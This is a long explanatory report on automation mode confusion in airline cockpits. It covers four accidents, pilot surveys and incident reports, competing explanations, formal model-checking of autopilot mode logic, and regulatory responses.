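The annunciator read HOLD from then on. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that neither of the two pilots nor the observer sitting behind them noticed the change. At about 500 feet the aircraft descended through the correct path at 1,200 feet a minute with its engines at idle. Asiana's procedures required a go-around if the approach was not stable by that height. The instructor remarked on the high rate of descent, according to the trade publication AIN, but did not make the required callout at 500 feet. At 90 feet, with the aircraft at 110 knots, he called "speed" and added thrust. The control column was soon fully back and shaking. Jet engines take several seconds to build thrust from idle, and the aircraft struck the seawall a little over a minute after the autothrottle changed to HOLD.

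The NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of the speed, and the late go-around. It named the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The other contributing factors were the crew's nonstandard communication about the automation, the captain's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

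Asiana and the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, drew different lessons from this. Asiana wanted an autothrottle that kept maintaining speed in HOLD mode, according to GBH, the Boston public broadcaster. In remarks quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics, Hart asked pilots to watch for surprises and take control when needed, and asked designers to aim for "minimizing surprises and uncertainties" as well as reliability.

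### The four accidents compared

| Accident | Type of problem | What the crew seem to have believed | Mode shown | Time from onset to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Wrong selection | The aircraft was descending at 3.3 degrees | Vertical speed | 58 seconds |
| Nagoya | Conflict between pilot and autopilot | Pushing the column would bring the aircraft down | Go-around | About 90 seconds |
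| Amsterdam | Faulty input | The autothrottle would hold the speed | RETARD | About 100 seconds |
| San Francisco | Misunderstood coupling | The autothrottle would hold the speed | HOLD | A little over a minute |

The annunciator was accurate in all four accidents. At Strasbourg and San Francisco, a pilot who had read the code and knew what it meant could have identified the problem at once. At Amsterdam the code had two meanings, and at Nagoya the captain already knew the mode. Requiring pilots to read the annunciator would therefore probably have helped in the first two accidents and done less in the others.

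Some crews also had little time. In the eye-tracking studies, pilots often still had not looked at a new mode 20 seconds after it appeared. That delay would hardly matter on a long cruise, but at Strasbourg it was a third of the time available. The Virgin Australia crew had several minutes to spot their falling speed, while the 777 at San Francisco lost more than 20 knots in about the last half minute.

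Investigators know what the automation did far better than they know what the pilots believed. Recorders captured the flight paths, and because the automation follows fixed rules, engineers could reproduce its behaviour in a simulation even where a mode had not been recorded. But the pilots died at Strasbourg, Nagoya and Amsterdam, so investigators have to infer their beliefs from a few remarks and control movements. Only the San Francisco pilots could explain what they had expected, and they may not have remembered accurately so soon after the accident.

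All four reports also discuss checks that don't depend on understanding the automation. At Amsterdam and San Francisco, the airlines' rules required the crew to abandon an unstable approach, and at Strasbourg, comparing height with distance would have revealed the error 18 seconds before impact. A crew can apply such checks without knowing why the aircraft is too low or too slow, which partly explains why investigators gave crew discipline at least as much weight as mode confusion. At Nagoya, the captain did decide to go around, but by then the stabilizer was fully nose-up, and the thrust he added for the climb helped to stall the aircraft.

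## How common is mode confusion, and does the term explain anything?

Airline pilots say automation surprises them two or three times a year, and nearly all of these events end harmlessly. Accidents are too rare to show how often crews misread their modes, so researchers rely on surveys and voluntary incident reports. The two methods miss different events. Researchers also disagree about whether terms such as "mode confusion" and "loss of awareness" explain a surprise or only name it.

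### What pilots remember

The figure of three a year comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts asked the pilots to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The median pilot had 7,500 flight hours and flew 28 flights a month. At that pace, three surprises a year is roughly one every 110 flights.

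Some of these surprises involved little confusion. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) quotes a pilot who described entering a new approach into the FMS while already flying the approach. In LNAV, the aircraft can then turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

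Brazilian researchers put similar questions to 145 pilots in June 2021, this time about mode confusion specifically, and published the results in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (2022). A third of the pilots reported no mode confusion in their last year of flying, and about half reported one to three cases. The published average is 2.01 a year, which is what results from taking the middle of each range that pilots could tick and counting "more than 20" as 20:

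(75 × 2 + 17 × 5 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 12.5 + 1 × 20) / 145 = 2.01

The pilot who ticked "more than 20" had also answered that mode confusion happened "rarely", and may have misread a question. Without the "more than 20" answer, the average is 1.9.

Three variants of VNAV made up 61% of the answers when pilots named the modes that had confused or surprised them. Pilots named VNAV SPD most often, probably because the system can switch to it during a descent without any pilot action. VNAV PTH follows a path that depends on a wind forecast. If an unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft above the path, VNAV lets the speed rise, up to a limit, to get back down. If the aircraft still cannot stay within 150 feet of the path, the mode changes to VNAV SPD, which holds a speed and stops following the path. The crew then has to regain the path while managing the speed, often shortly before landing.

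This ranking mainly describes the Boeing 737. The researchers recruited through an association of pilots at Gol, an airline that flies 737s, and 81% of respondents flew that type. The survey listed all of the 737's modes but only some Airbus modes. The year before the survey also fell during the pandemic, when many pilots flew less than usual, so two cases a year may understate the normal rate.

As with the earlier surveys, pilots who remember a surprise are probably more likely to answer, which would make the averages too high. But the surveys miss wrong beliefs that were never discovered, and these could be much more common.

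### What pilots report to NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched it for reports from US airline crews in 2012 that mentioned automation. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise.

These 234 reports cannot show how often surprises happen. If just 10,000 pilots, a fraction of those US airlines employ, had three surprises a year, that would be 30,000 surprises. Crews also choose what to report. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, which gives them a reason to report a missed altitude but little reason to report a puzzling mode change that had no effect. ASRS staff write that the real power of the data lies in the narratives.

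In the narratives, the surprise was an unexpected mode change in only ten of the 234 cases. In 149, the aircraft had strayed substantially in speed, height or direction before the crew noticed. Most crews therefore noticed the result first, and they or the researchers had to work out the cause afterwards.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 (66%), the trigger was something the pilots did, such as entering the wrong value. But in 73 of those 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in about 28 they were dealing with an equipment problem. More than half of all surprises happened during arrival and approach, when controllers change their instructions most often. Trippe and Mauro suggest that simpler arrival procedures would prevent many surprises without any change to the aircraft.

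Controllers also noticed some problems before the pilots did, including 63% of the deviations from course. In the Dutch survey, no pilot said a controller had discovered the surprise. The difference probably comes from the samples, because pilots would especially want to report a deviation to NASA if a controller had spotted it.

### Surprises and the accident rate

The worldwide accident rate in 2019 was 1.13 per million flights, 60% lower than in 2001, according to airline industry figures quoted in *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026). One automation surprise in every 110 flights is about 9,000 per million flights. Even if every accident had involved an automation surprise, no more than about one surprise in 8,000 would have led to an accident.

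One Dutch pilot reported damage to the aircraft. One case among the 180 surprises in the survey would imply about 50 such cases per million flights, over 40 times the accident rate. The damage may have been too slight to count as an accident, or some pilots may have described a memorable surprise instead of their latest one. A single event is not enough to estimate a rate.

Automation is part of the reason the accident rate has fallen. Trippe and Mauro write that it has greatly reduced errors due to fatigue and made navigation more precise. Airlines also gained better terrain warnings, engines and training over the same years, so the fall can't be credited to autopilots alone. The fall also doesn't show that mode confusion has become less important, because its share of the remaining accidents could rise as other causes become rarer. Mohrmann, a researcher at Delft University of Technology,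 argues that crews' difficulty with complex and opaque systems is now a key limit on further improvement, and that the accident rate shows signs of levelling off.

### A lapse of attention or a reasonable reading

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch answers to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute problems with automation to complacency. Because the system nearly always works, pilots come to trust it too much, check it less and lose awareness of what it is doing. This explanation depends on comparing how pilots divide their attention with an ideal, and its remedy is to make them less prone to complacency.

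Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) start from sensemaking, the continuous process of fitting what one sees to what one expects. A crew reads new information in light of its working interpretation of the situation. Small discrepancies can fit that interpretation, as idle thrust did at Amsterdam while the aircraft was descending steeply. The crew is surprised when a discrepancy is too large to fit, and then has to find a new interpretation. The remedy is to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information.

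De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions:

| Question | If complacency is the cause | If sensemaking is the better account | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did their trust in the automation fall? | Often considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a marked fall |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot, as the mismatch grew | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% the other pilot |
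| What caused it? | Too much trust, lack of awareness | Gaps in knowledge of the system | 63% ticked "system malfunction" |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favoured sensemaking. The first does so fairly clearly, though a pilot who learns that the automation was working correctly has little reason to trust it less. The second is weak evidence because the survey asked about surprises pilots remembered, and people tend to remember the ones they noticed themselves. De Boer and Dekker also report that the answers to these two questions were very unlikely to be due to chance, but their test only compares the answers with an even spread across the options, which neither explanation predicts.

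The third result depends on how De Boer and Dekker interpreted "system malfunction". Because certified equipment rarely fails, they counted it as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system. Many of these pilots may well have misunderstood it, but others may have been right about the malfunction. The percentages for the other causes are also hard to compare. The 12% for too much trust is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots ticked, whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, too much trust comes to 21%, about the same as the 19% for lack of knowledge, if that figure is also a share of surprises. When pilots rated how often each factor was involved in surprises generally, lack of knowledge scored 3.1 out of 6 and too much trust 2.9.

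The survey results therefore support sensemaking more than complacency, but they do not rule out complacency. The two could also work together, since a pilot who trusts the automation will look for discrepancies less often and take longer to find one.

### Naming a problem and explaining it

Long before this survey, in a 2004 paper, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" relabel an outcome without explaining it. If an investigator writes that a crew flew too low because it had lost mode awareness, and the only evidence for the lost awareness is that the crew flew too low, the explanation is circular. It also attributes the error to the pilot's state of mind, and De Boer and Dekker conclude that such terms end up merely blaming the operator.

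The Brazilian questionnaire, for example, gave pilots a list of possible causes of mode confusion, and lack of mode awareness tied with high workload as the most common answer. That answer explains little, because lacking awareness of the modes is close to what mode confusion means.

The usual reply is that mode confusion explains an error when researchers can name the rule involved and the pilots' wrong belief about it. For example, they can test the claim that "the pilots expected the aircraft to stop at the new altitude, but altitude capture had already begun, so the change had no effect." They can ask other pilots what would happen, change the rule or the display, and see whether the mistake becomes rarer. If the explanation is right, we would also expect some designs to mislead many pilots and others to mislead few. Mauro and colleagues found that most pilots could explain one event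 and few could explain others, whatever their experience. If surprises were mainly due to inattentive individuals, the results should have varied less from one event to another.

Studies from different decades also link mode confusion mainly to vertical path and speed. According to the Brazilian paper, Vakil and colleagues examined 300 ASRS reports in 1995 and classed 184 as mode awareness problems. About 63% of the classified reports concerned vertical path and speed. In the Brazilian survey 26 years later, 89% of pilots chose vertical path and speed as the area with the most complex and confusing modes.

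This evidence suggests that VNAV itself is harder to follow, but does not prove it. Pilots use VNAV often, and they use it in descents, when they are busiest. Researchers would need to know how many hours crews spend in each mode, which none of these studies measured. Mauro and colleagues also chose events that were already known to surprise crews. A stricter test would predict which rules will mislead pilots before anyone has reported trouble with them. Javaux tried this for the 737, but without an independent check of his predictions.

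### Sensors, lost skills and rigid habits

Even a pilot who knows every mode rule can be surprised if a sensor gives the automation false information, as the altimeter did at Amsterdam. Trippe and Mauro list undetected sensor failures among the causes of surprise. They traced 24% of the 213 cases to the automation or another aircraft system, and for autopilot disconnections the share was 80%. But pilots seldom learned what the maintenance crew found, so some of these apparent faults may have been misunderstandings.

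A crew may also have lost the skills it needs to catch a problem. NASA researchers and colleagues tested this in a 2014 study of 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. When the pilots flew by hand, they could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the mental work that the FMS normally does. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, approach and go-around by radio beacon without a significant error, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach.

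The researchers then caused an altimeter to lag and disabled the warning that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check another altimeter, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed system, which left no reliable speed reading in the cockpit, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

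About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers suggested that pilots keep these skills if they follow the FMS closely as it works and lose them if they don't. But they tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss from what pilots said about their past training and lack of recent practice.

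The findings matter for mode confusion because simple checks, such as comparing height with distance, depend on these skills.

Mohrmann puts more weight on how airlines train and manage crews. In his account, decades of emphasis on following procedures have made pilots very reliable in foreseen situations but poor at adapting to unforeseen ones. He calls the combination of rigid automation and rigid crews "brittle". On this view, a crew may fail to recover from a surprise even if it was not to blame for the misunderstanding.

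### What counts as an automation failure

If automation fails only when a component breaks, the autothrottles at Amsterdam and San Francisco worked, because their software followed its rules. Counting every unexpected result as a failure would include them, but it would also include a pilot's typing error. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that definitions at either extreme weaken the models researchers use to predict how people respond to failures.

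Skraaning and Jamieson reviewed three aviation events and proposed three categories of automation failure. In an elementary failure, a function stops or gives bad output. Systemic failures include automation that works as designed but on false data, or in conditions its designers did not plan for. Breakdowns in human-automation interaction include hidden modes and displays that mislead the operator. Mistakes by people and organisations, such as poor training, form a separate group. Skraaning and Jamieson later placed the Amsterdam and San Francisco accidents in both the systemic and the interaction categories.

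Their article drew 15 commentaries. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human-factors specialists' main job is to specify what the interface should show the crew, whether or not anything has broken. His list includes the automation's current targets, how close it is to a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to place each failure within a larger system of several people and machines.

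Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that safety research needs such a classification, though she thinks it could help people who test new systems. She worries mainly about blame. Labels such as "automation failure" and "human performance challenges" direct attention to the technology or the operator, while the organisation that approved the design or the training may escape scrutiny. A pilot who doesn't know a mode may have had poor training, but the interface may also have made the mode hard to learn. Chiou would therefore give one event several labels.

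Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted a tool for designing experiments. Researchers commonly test people by making the automation stop suddenly, and none of the commentators defended this as realistic. A sudden stop is a particularly poor model of mode confusion, in which the automation keeps working. But Skraaning and Jamieson resisted calls to widen the definition much further, because a category that includes every bad outcome would be hard to test in a simulator.

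## Can mode confusion be found by analysing the logic before an aircraft flies?

Engineers can find many of the traps that lead to mode confusion before an aircraft flies. They write the mode logic in advance, so a computer can follow every path through it and compare each step with what a pilot would expect. Researchers at NASA, the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International developed this approach in the late 1990s. It is good at finding rules that could mislead a pilot, but an analyst first has to write down what pilots believe, because the specification doesn't include it.

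### Two machines, one set of events

The method treats the automation as a finite state machine, which is a limited set of states with a rule, *f*, that gives the next state for each event. The analyst then writes a second, smaller machine for the pilot's mental model, with its own states and its own rule, *g*. Both machines receive the same events, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing its target altitude. If the automation is in state *s*, the mental model is in state *m* and the event is *u*, the two move together:

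(*s*, *m*) → (*f*(*s*, *u*), *g*(*m*, *u*))

A program called a model checker then works through all the pairs that can occur:

1. It starts with a list that contains only the initial pair.
2. It takes a pair from the list, applies every possible event to it, and adds any pair that is not yet on the list.
3. It checks whether the automation and the mental model agree in each new pair. If they don't, it prints the events that led there.
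4. It stops when there are no new pairs to add.

The search always ends, because there can be no more pairs than the number of automation states multiplied by the number of mental-model states. Test flights and simulator sessions cover only a small fraction of these pairs. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu argue for such methods because it is hard to anticipate how the parts of a complex system will interact.

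Agreement can't require the pilot to know every internal detail, since nobody could operate such a system. *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, by Heymann and Degani, starts from the distinctions a user needs for the task. Their example is a car transmission with eight internal states: three in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The transmission switches between states within a gear automatically, and the driver changes gear with a lever. The driver needs to know only the current gear and the next one.

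A display with only three gear names is not quite enough, because pushing the lever up leads to medium from two of the low states but to high from the third, and the driver can't tell which will happen. Showing all eight states would solve this but add a lot of detail the driver doesn't need. Heymann and Degani therefore ask for an interface and manual that are correct first, and then as small as possible. One of their candidate displays splits low gear in two, according to what the next upward push will do. They also describe a procedure for computing such a reduced description automatically.

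Degani and Heymann's work distinguishes three faults in a user's model, all of which have appeared among airline pilots:

- In an **error state**, the user's model and the machine are in different modes. A driver who always expects medium after low is in an error state when the transmission goes to high.
- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a change that the user's model doesn't include. This is the position of a pilot who doesn't know that vertical speed mode can revert to level change.
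- In an **augmenting state**, the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment made this mistake about cancelling the approach mode.

### A climb through 5,000 feet

The standard test case for this method comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. NASA researcher Everett Palmer published the case in 1995, and Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. One crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

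1. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed the altitude capture, and selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the IAS button. In this mode the aircraft climbs at whatever rate holds a selected airspeed. The capture was still armed.
3. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off. The pitch mode changed to ALT CAP (altitude capture), and the code ALT disappeared from the armed field.
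4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The pitch mode changed back to vertical speed, and now nothing was armed.
5. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed altitude hold. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

In real traffic, that overshoot would have used up half of the normal 1,000-foot vertical separation between aircraft. The captain's explanation was also wrong. The capture had armed, and the automation had then disarmed it in the normal course of levelling off.

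Until the autopilot starts to level off, a pilot can switch between vertical speed and IAS, or change the rate, without affecting where the climb ends. Once levelling off has begun, either action cancels it, and the autopilot no longer stops the climb at the selected altitude. If the captain had finished turning the wheel just before the mode changed, the autopilot would have captured 5,000 feet. The annunciator did show the change, but nobody could have read it and stopped turning the wheel within a tenth of a second.

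### Searching for the trap

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote the logic for this case as a small state machine. It has four pitch modes (vertical speed, IAS, altitude capture and altitude hold) and a yes-or-no variable for whether the capture is armed, which makes eight possible states. The pilot's model has only two, because the pilot either expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude or doesn't. In this model, an armed capture stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model leaves out the altitude capture mode, since a pilot could reasonably see it as a detail of how the capture works.

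The two machines agree when this statement is true:

pilot expects a capture = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is ALT CAP)

Rushby gave both machines to a search program called Murφ, which found a disagreement after three events:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
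| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

This is a simplified version of the problem the simulator crew ran into. In the last row the automation is in the same state as in the first, as though the pilot had never armed anything. The search took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s PC.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the trap by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude and altitude hold engaged. When Rushby put this repair into his model, the search found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the repaired system cancelled the capture, but the pilot still expected it to be in force. Rushby writes that Leveson and Palmer's own specification has the same problem, though they had warned that their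 repair might conflict with other goals.

Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold would only suspend the capture. The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling off would think the capture was off, while the aircraft continued to level off. He made the button do nothing in that phase, and the search then found no errors. Seven states remained possible: ALT CAP with the capture armed, and each of the other three modes with it armed or not.

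The analysis found no error after the last repair, but the repair gives pilots another rule to learn. Rushby added the exception to both machines, so the pilot's model now includes the rule that the capture button has no effect while the aircraft is levelling off. A real pilot who didn't know this would risk the confusion over ignored button presses that Joshi and colleagues describe.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random. As expected, the search found many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and a pilot who checked it before every action and corrected any wrong belief. With the repaired logic, the pilot's expectation was right after every action. The result can help a designer choose what to display, but it assumes a pilot who always looks, and the eye-tracking studies found that pilots often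 don't.

### A business jet's flight guidance system

Rushby deliberately kept his model tiny and did not know whether it matched a real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. NASA's Langley Research Center and Rockwell Collins tried the approach on something closer to an industrial design. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, by Butler, Miller and colleagues, first described the project. The example was the mode logic of a flight guidance system for a business jet or commuter aircraft. Collins engineers had based it on several systems but simplified it.

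Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, connected a working model of this logic to a mock-up of the panel and the main display. A diagram beside the mock-up lit up the current state of each mode. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists could press a button and watch both the display and the logic behind it. Miller and Potts report that every demonstration started a vigorous discussion among the three groups.

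Watching the diagram revealed that "armed" meant different things for the lateral and vertical halves of the approach mode. When the pilot armed the lateral half, it took control at once and cancelled the previous lateral mode. When the vertical half armed, the previous vertical mode stayed in control until the aircraft reached the glideslope. Engineers had missed this inconsistency in several inspections of the written specification.

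Miller and Potts also found that one wheel on the panel behaved differently depending on the mode. In pitch mode or vertical speed mode, turning it changed the target but not the mode. In altitude hold, turning it cancelled the mode and engaged pitch mode. The main display also gave almost no help in telling an armed navigation mode from an armed approach mode. The annunciations were the same, and only the lamps beside two buttons on the panel differed.

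Four years later, Joshi and colleagues used automated tools to search a version of this system for such features. They did not write a mental model. Instead they made a claim about the logic that was probably false and studied the ways in which it failed. A committee of engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists had picked out roll mode as one that crews might not expect. It is the default lateral mode, and the system drops into it when another lateral mode ends. People who knew the specification listed 19 ways to enter roll mode. Checking the list took two stages:

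1. The researchers tested whether each of the 19 conditions always led to roll mode. Several did not. For example, pressing the flight level change button with the annunciations off should have engaged roll mode, but it did not if a pilot pressed the heading button at the same moment.
2. They then tried to prove that nothing outside the corrected list could lead to roll mode. The proof failed and revealed two more ways, which made 21.

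Neither addition was surprising in hindsight, but the people who knew the logic best had an incomplete list, so a pilot with a manual is unlikely to have a more complete one.

Joshi and colleagues used a similar procedure for every button. They worked out which facts determined its effect, then checked whether the pilot could see all of them. This revealed the hidden mode that affects the flight director button. To find ignored inputs, they tried to prove that every press had some visible effect, and collected the exceptions. Their final list of possible problems also included unintended side effects and missing feedback.

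One of their proofs succeeded, showing that any two states with different modes must produce different displays. But the result depends heavily on what the analysts include. Their definition of "different modes" covered only one side of the flight deck, so it left out the other pilot's flight director, the source of the hidden mode. The proof also doesn't establish that a pilot would notice the difference between two displays. The navigation and approach modes in Miller and Potts's example would pass this test if the analyst counted the lamps beside the buttons as part of the display.

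The choice of software matters too. Luettgen and Carreno (1999) modelled a flight guidance system in three search programs, including Murφ, and found that the programs had complementary strengths.

### Guessing what pilots believe

An analyst who compares the logic with a mental model has to supply the mental model. Rushby knew about Palmer's case when he wrote his model, so he knew what kind of mistake he was looking for, but an engineer with a new autopilot doesn't have a list of known surprises to start from. Rushby's model is plausible, since many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues studied could not explain a similar event. But another pilot's model might include ALT CAP, and then the search would find no error in the original logic.

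Rushby answers that the analyst is looking for error-prone designs and does not have to describe any particular pilot. A few natural expectations, perhaps taken from training materials, are enough to find some of the flaws. As future work, he suggested starting from the manual's rules and simplifying them as Javaux thinks pilots' memories do, by dropping conditions that are nearly always met. Any error the search then found would be one that experienced pilots might well make.

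*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models of pilots and other operators for use in designing more autonomous aircraft, including ones with a single pilot. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it. Wang and Pinto consider the human considerably harder to model, because the model has to account for psychological and social influences that are hard to express mathematically. Even workload, one of the most studied of these influences, has no generally accepted definition.

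A state machine for the pilot's beliefs also omits most of what happens in a pilot's mind. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not cover whether an operator can recall the right mental model or faces excessive demands on attention. In the Virgin Australia climb, the pilots forgot to go back to VNAV. An analyst could model forgetting, as Rushby did, but then nearly every design would fail somewhere and the search would no longer single out the bad ones.

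### Too many warnings, and too few

A search can report disagreements that would never matter. Rushby's model allowed impossible sequences, such as an aircraft arriving at its altitude before coming near it. These extra sequences are harmless if the search finds no errors, because the real system can do less than the model. If it finds one, somebody has to check whether the sequence could occur in flight. For this kind of work, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search, which can cover every sequence of events in a simplified system, with a simulation that can follow a few of them in realistic detail.

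Some disagreements are real but harmless, or are side effects of something useful. Miller and Potts thought that turning the wheel to leave altitude hold might be an intuitive shortcut. They also defended the flight director button, which hides the steering cues but leaves the mode codes visible when the autopilot is on, because US regulations require the codes to stay. They concluded that specialists have to judge each case separately. Neither Rushby nor Joshi and colleagues tested in a simulator whether the features they found misled pilots, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

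Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked the specification of an automated driving system. They found 23 transitions in which the specification allowed more than one result, and traced them to only three ambiguities. Another test flagged 52 transitions in which the system might not communicate its state to the driver properly. Other researchers have extended formal analysis to healthcare. *Supporting the analysis of safety critical user interfaces*, by Campos, Fayollas and colleagues, compares three tools meant to find flaws early in the design of safety-critical interfaces.

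The more serious gap is in what the models leave out. Engineers routinely search tens of millions of states in computer hardware, so even 1,870 mode combinations are few enough to check. VNAV is harder because its behaviour depends on altitude, speed, wind and the programmed route, which can take far too many values to list. Rushby replaced the altitude with two events, "near" and "arrived", which was enough for Palmer's case but would not be for a descent in which a tailwind pushes the aircraft off VNAV's path.

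To keep their example manageable, Miller and Potts left out the more complex vertical navigation modes, which pilots most often name as confusing. They also left out most failures, including failed sensors. A search of their model could have found a rule like the one that disabled automatic speed control at San Francisco, if the system had contained one, but not the problem at Amsterdam, which began with a false altimeter reading.

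### When the smallest correct model is too big

Rushby also proposed using the search to measure complexity. If the simplest mental model that can keep up with the automation needs many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. His own example is small enough to count. In the original logic, a pilot who wants to predict whether the aircraft will level off has to distinguish four situations:

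- The capture is off.
- The capture is armed.
- The aircraft is levelling off.
- The aircraft is levelling off, and the pilot has pressed the capture button again, which arms a second capture.

The pilot's model in Rushby's search has only two. After his repairs the number falls to three, because the second press no longer does anything.

Three situations are easy to teach, but Javaux needed 44 rules for just four of the 737's vertical modes. Some of these rules could probably be merged without making a pilot's predictions wrong, and Heymann and Degani's procedure is designed to find how many. If the smallest correct description is still too long to remember, more training is unlikely to be enough, and the designer would have to simplify the logic or display more of it.

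### From example to aircraft

Neither of the Rockwell Collins studies documents a change to a certified autopilot. Miller and Potts state that their example does not describe an actual or planned Collins product. Joshi and colleagues describe only how engineers could use the results of analysing a real system.

The company later used a model checker on the mode logic of a product, the FCS 5000 flight control system for business and regional jets. In a 2010 article, Miller and two colleagues described finding errors in an early version of the specification, cases where the logic did not do what its engineers wanted. Correcting such errors makes the automation more predictable, but it doesn't fix rules that work as intended and still mislead pilots, like the one that cancelled the altitude capture in Palmer's case.

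## What have regulators, manufacturers and airlines changed, and has it worked?

Since the mid-1990s, regulators have rewritten the certification rules for autopilots, many airlines have told crews to announce mode changes, and researchers have built displays that pilots understand better in tests. Few of those displays have reached airliners. In 2013, a US government and industry group reviewed the results and found that pilots still commonly selected the wrong mode or misunderstood the one they were in.

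### The 1996 warning

The Nagoya accident led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine how crews and automation work together on all modern airliners. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) presents the findings of a team from the FAA, NASA and the European aviation authorities. The team studied aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, drew on incident reports and research, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations.

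The team heard "a universal message of concern" about mode awareness on every aircraft it examined. The weaknesses did not depend on the manufacturer, the airline or whether the aircraft type had crashed. The team therefore asked for changes to design, certification, training and air traffic control together, and warned that treating one problem in isolation could make flying less safe. Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, gives the number of recommendations as 51. The team expected resistance because economic pressure discourages safety changes that have no strong link to an accident.

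### Naming the manoeuvre

Annunciator codes mostly describe how the automation is controlling the aircraft, so pilots have to work out the resulting manoeuvre. This was especially hard on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), 289 rules governed changes between its vertical modes, and pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

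Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested an annunciator that names the manoeuvre instead. They first surveyed MD-11 pilots at the cargo airline Federal Express, and 203 replied. Of these, 64% said the automation at least occasionally slowed the aircraft too early in a descent or approach. Only 23% thought pilots needed no further training in reading the existing annunciator.

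Two situations from a descent illustrate the problem:

- **Late descent.** A controller has kept the aircraft high, past the point where the FMS planned to start down. Once the aircraft is allowed to descend, the automation flies faster than planned, about 10 knots below the speed limit, to get back to its path quickly.
- **Descent overspeed.** The path calculated by the FMS turns out to be too steep. The automation holds the planned speed and waits for the path to become shallower further down.

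The existing annunciator showed PITCH and IDLE in both cases, because the engines were at idle and the autopilot was controlling the speed by moving the nose. The only difference was the target speed, 355 knots in one example and 340 in the other. The new annunciator showed LATE DESCENT in one case and DESCENT OVERSPEED in the other. LATE DESCENT also warns the pilot that the aircraft may miss an altitude restriction.

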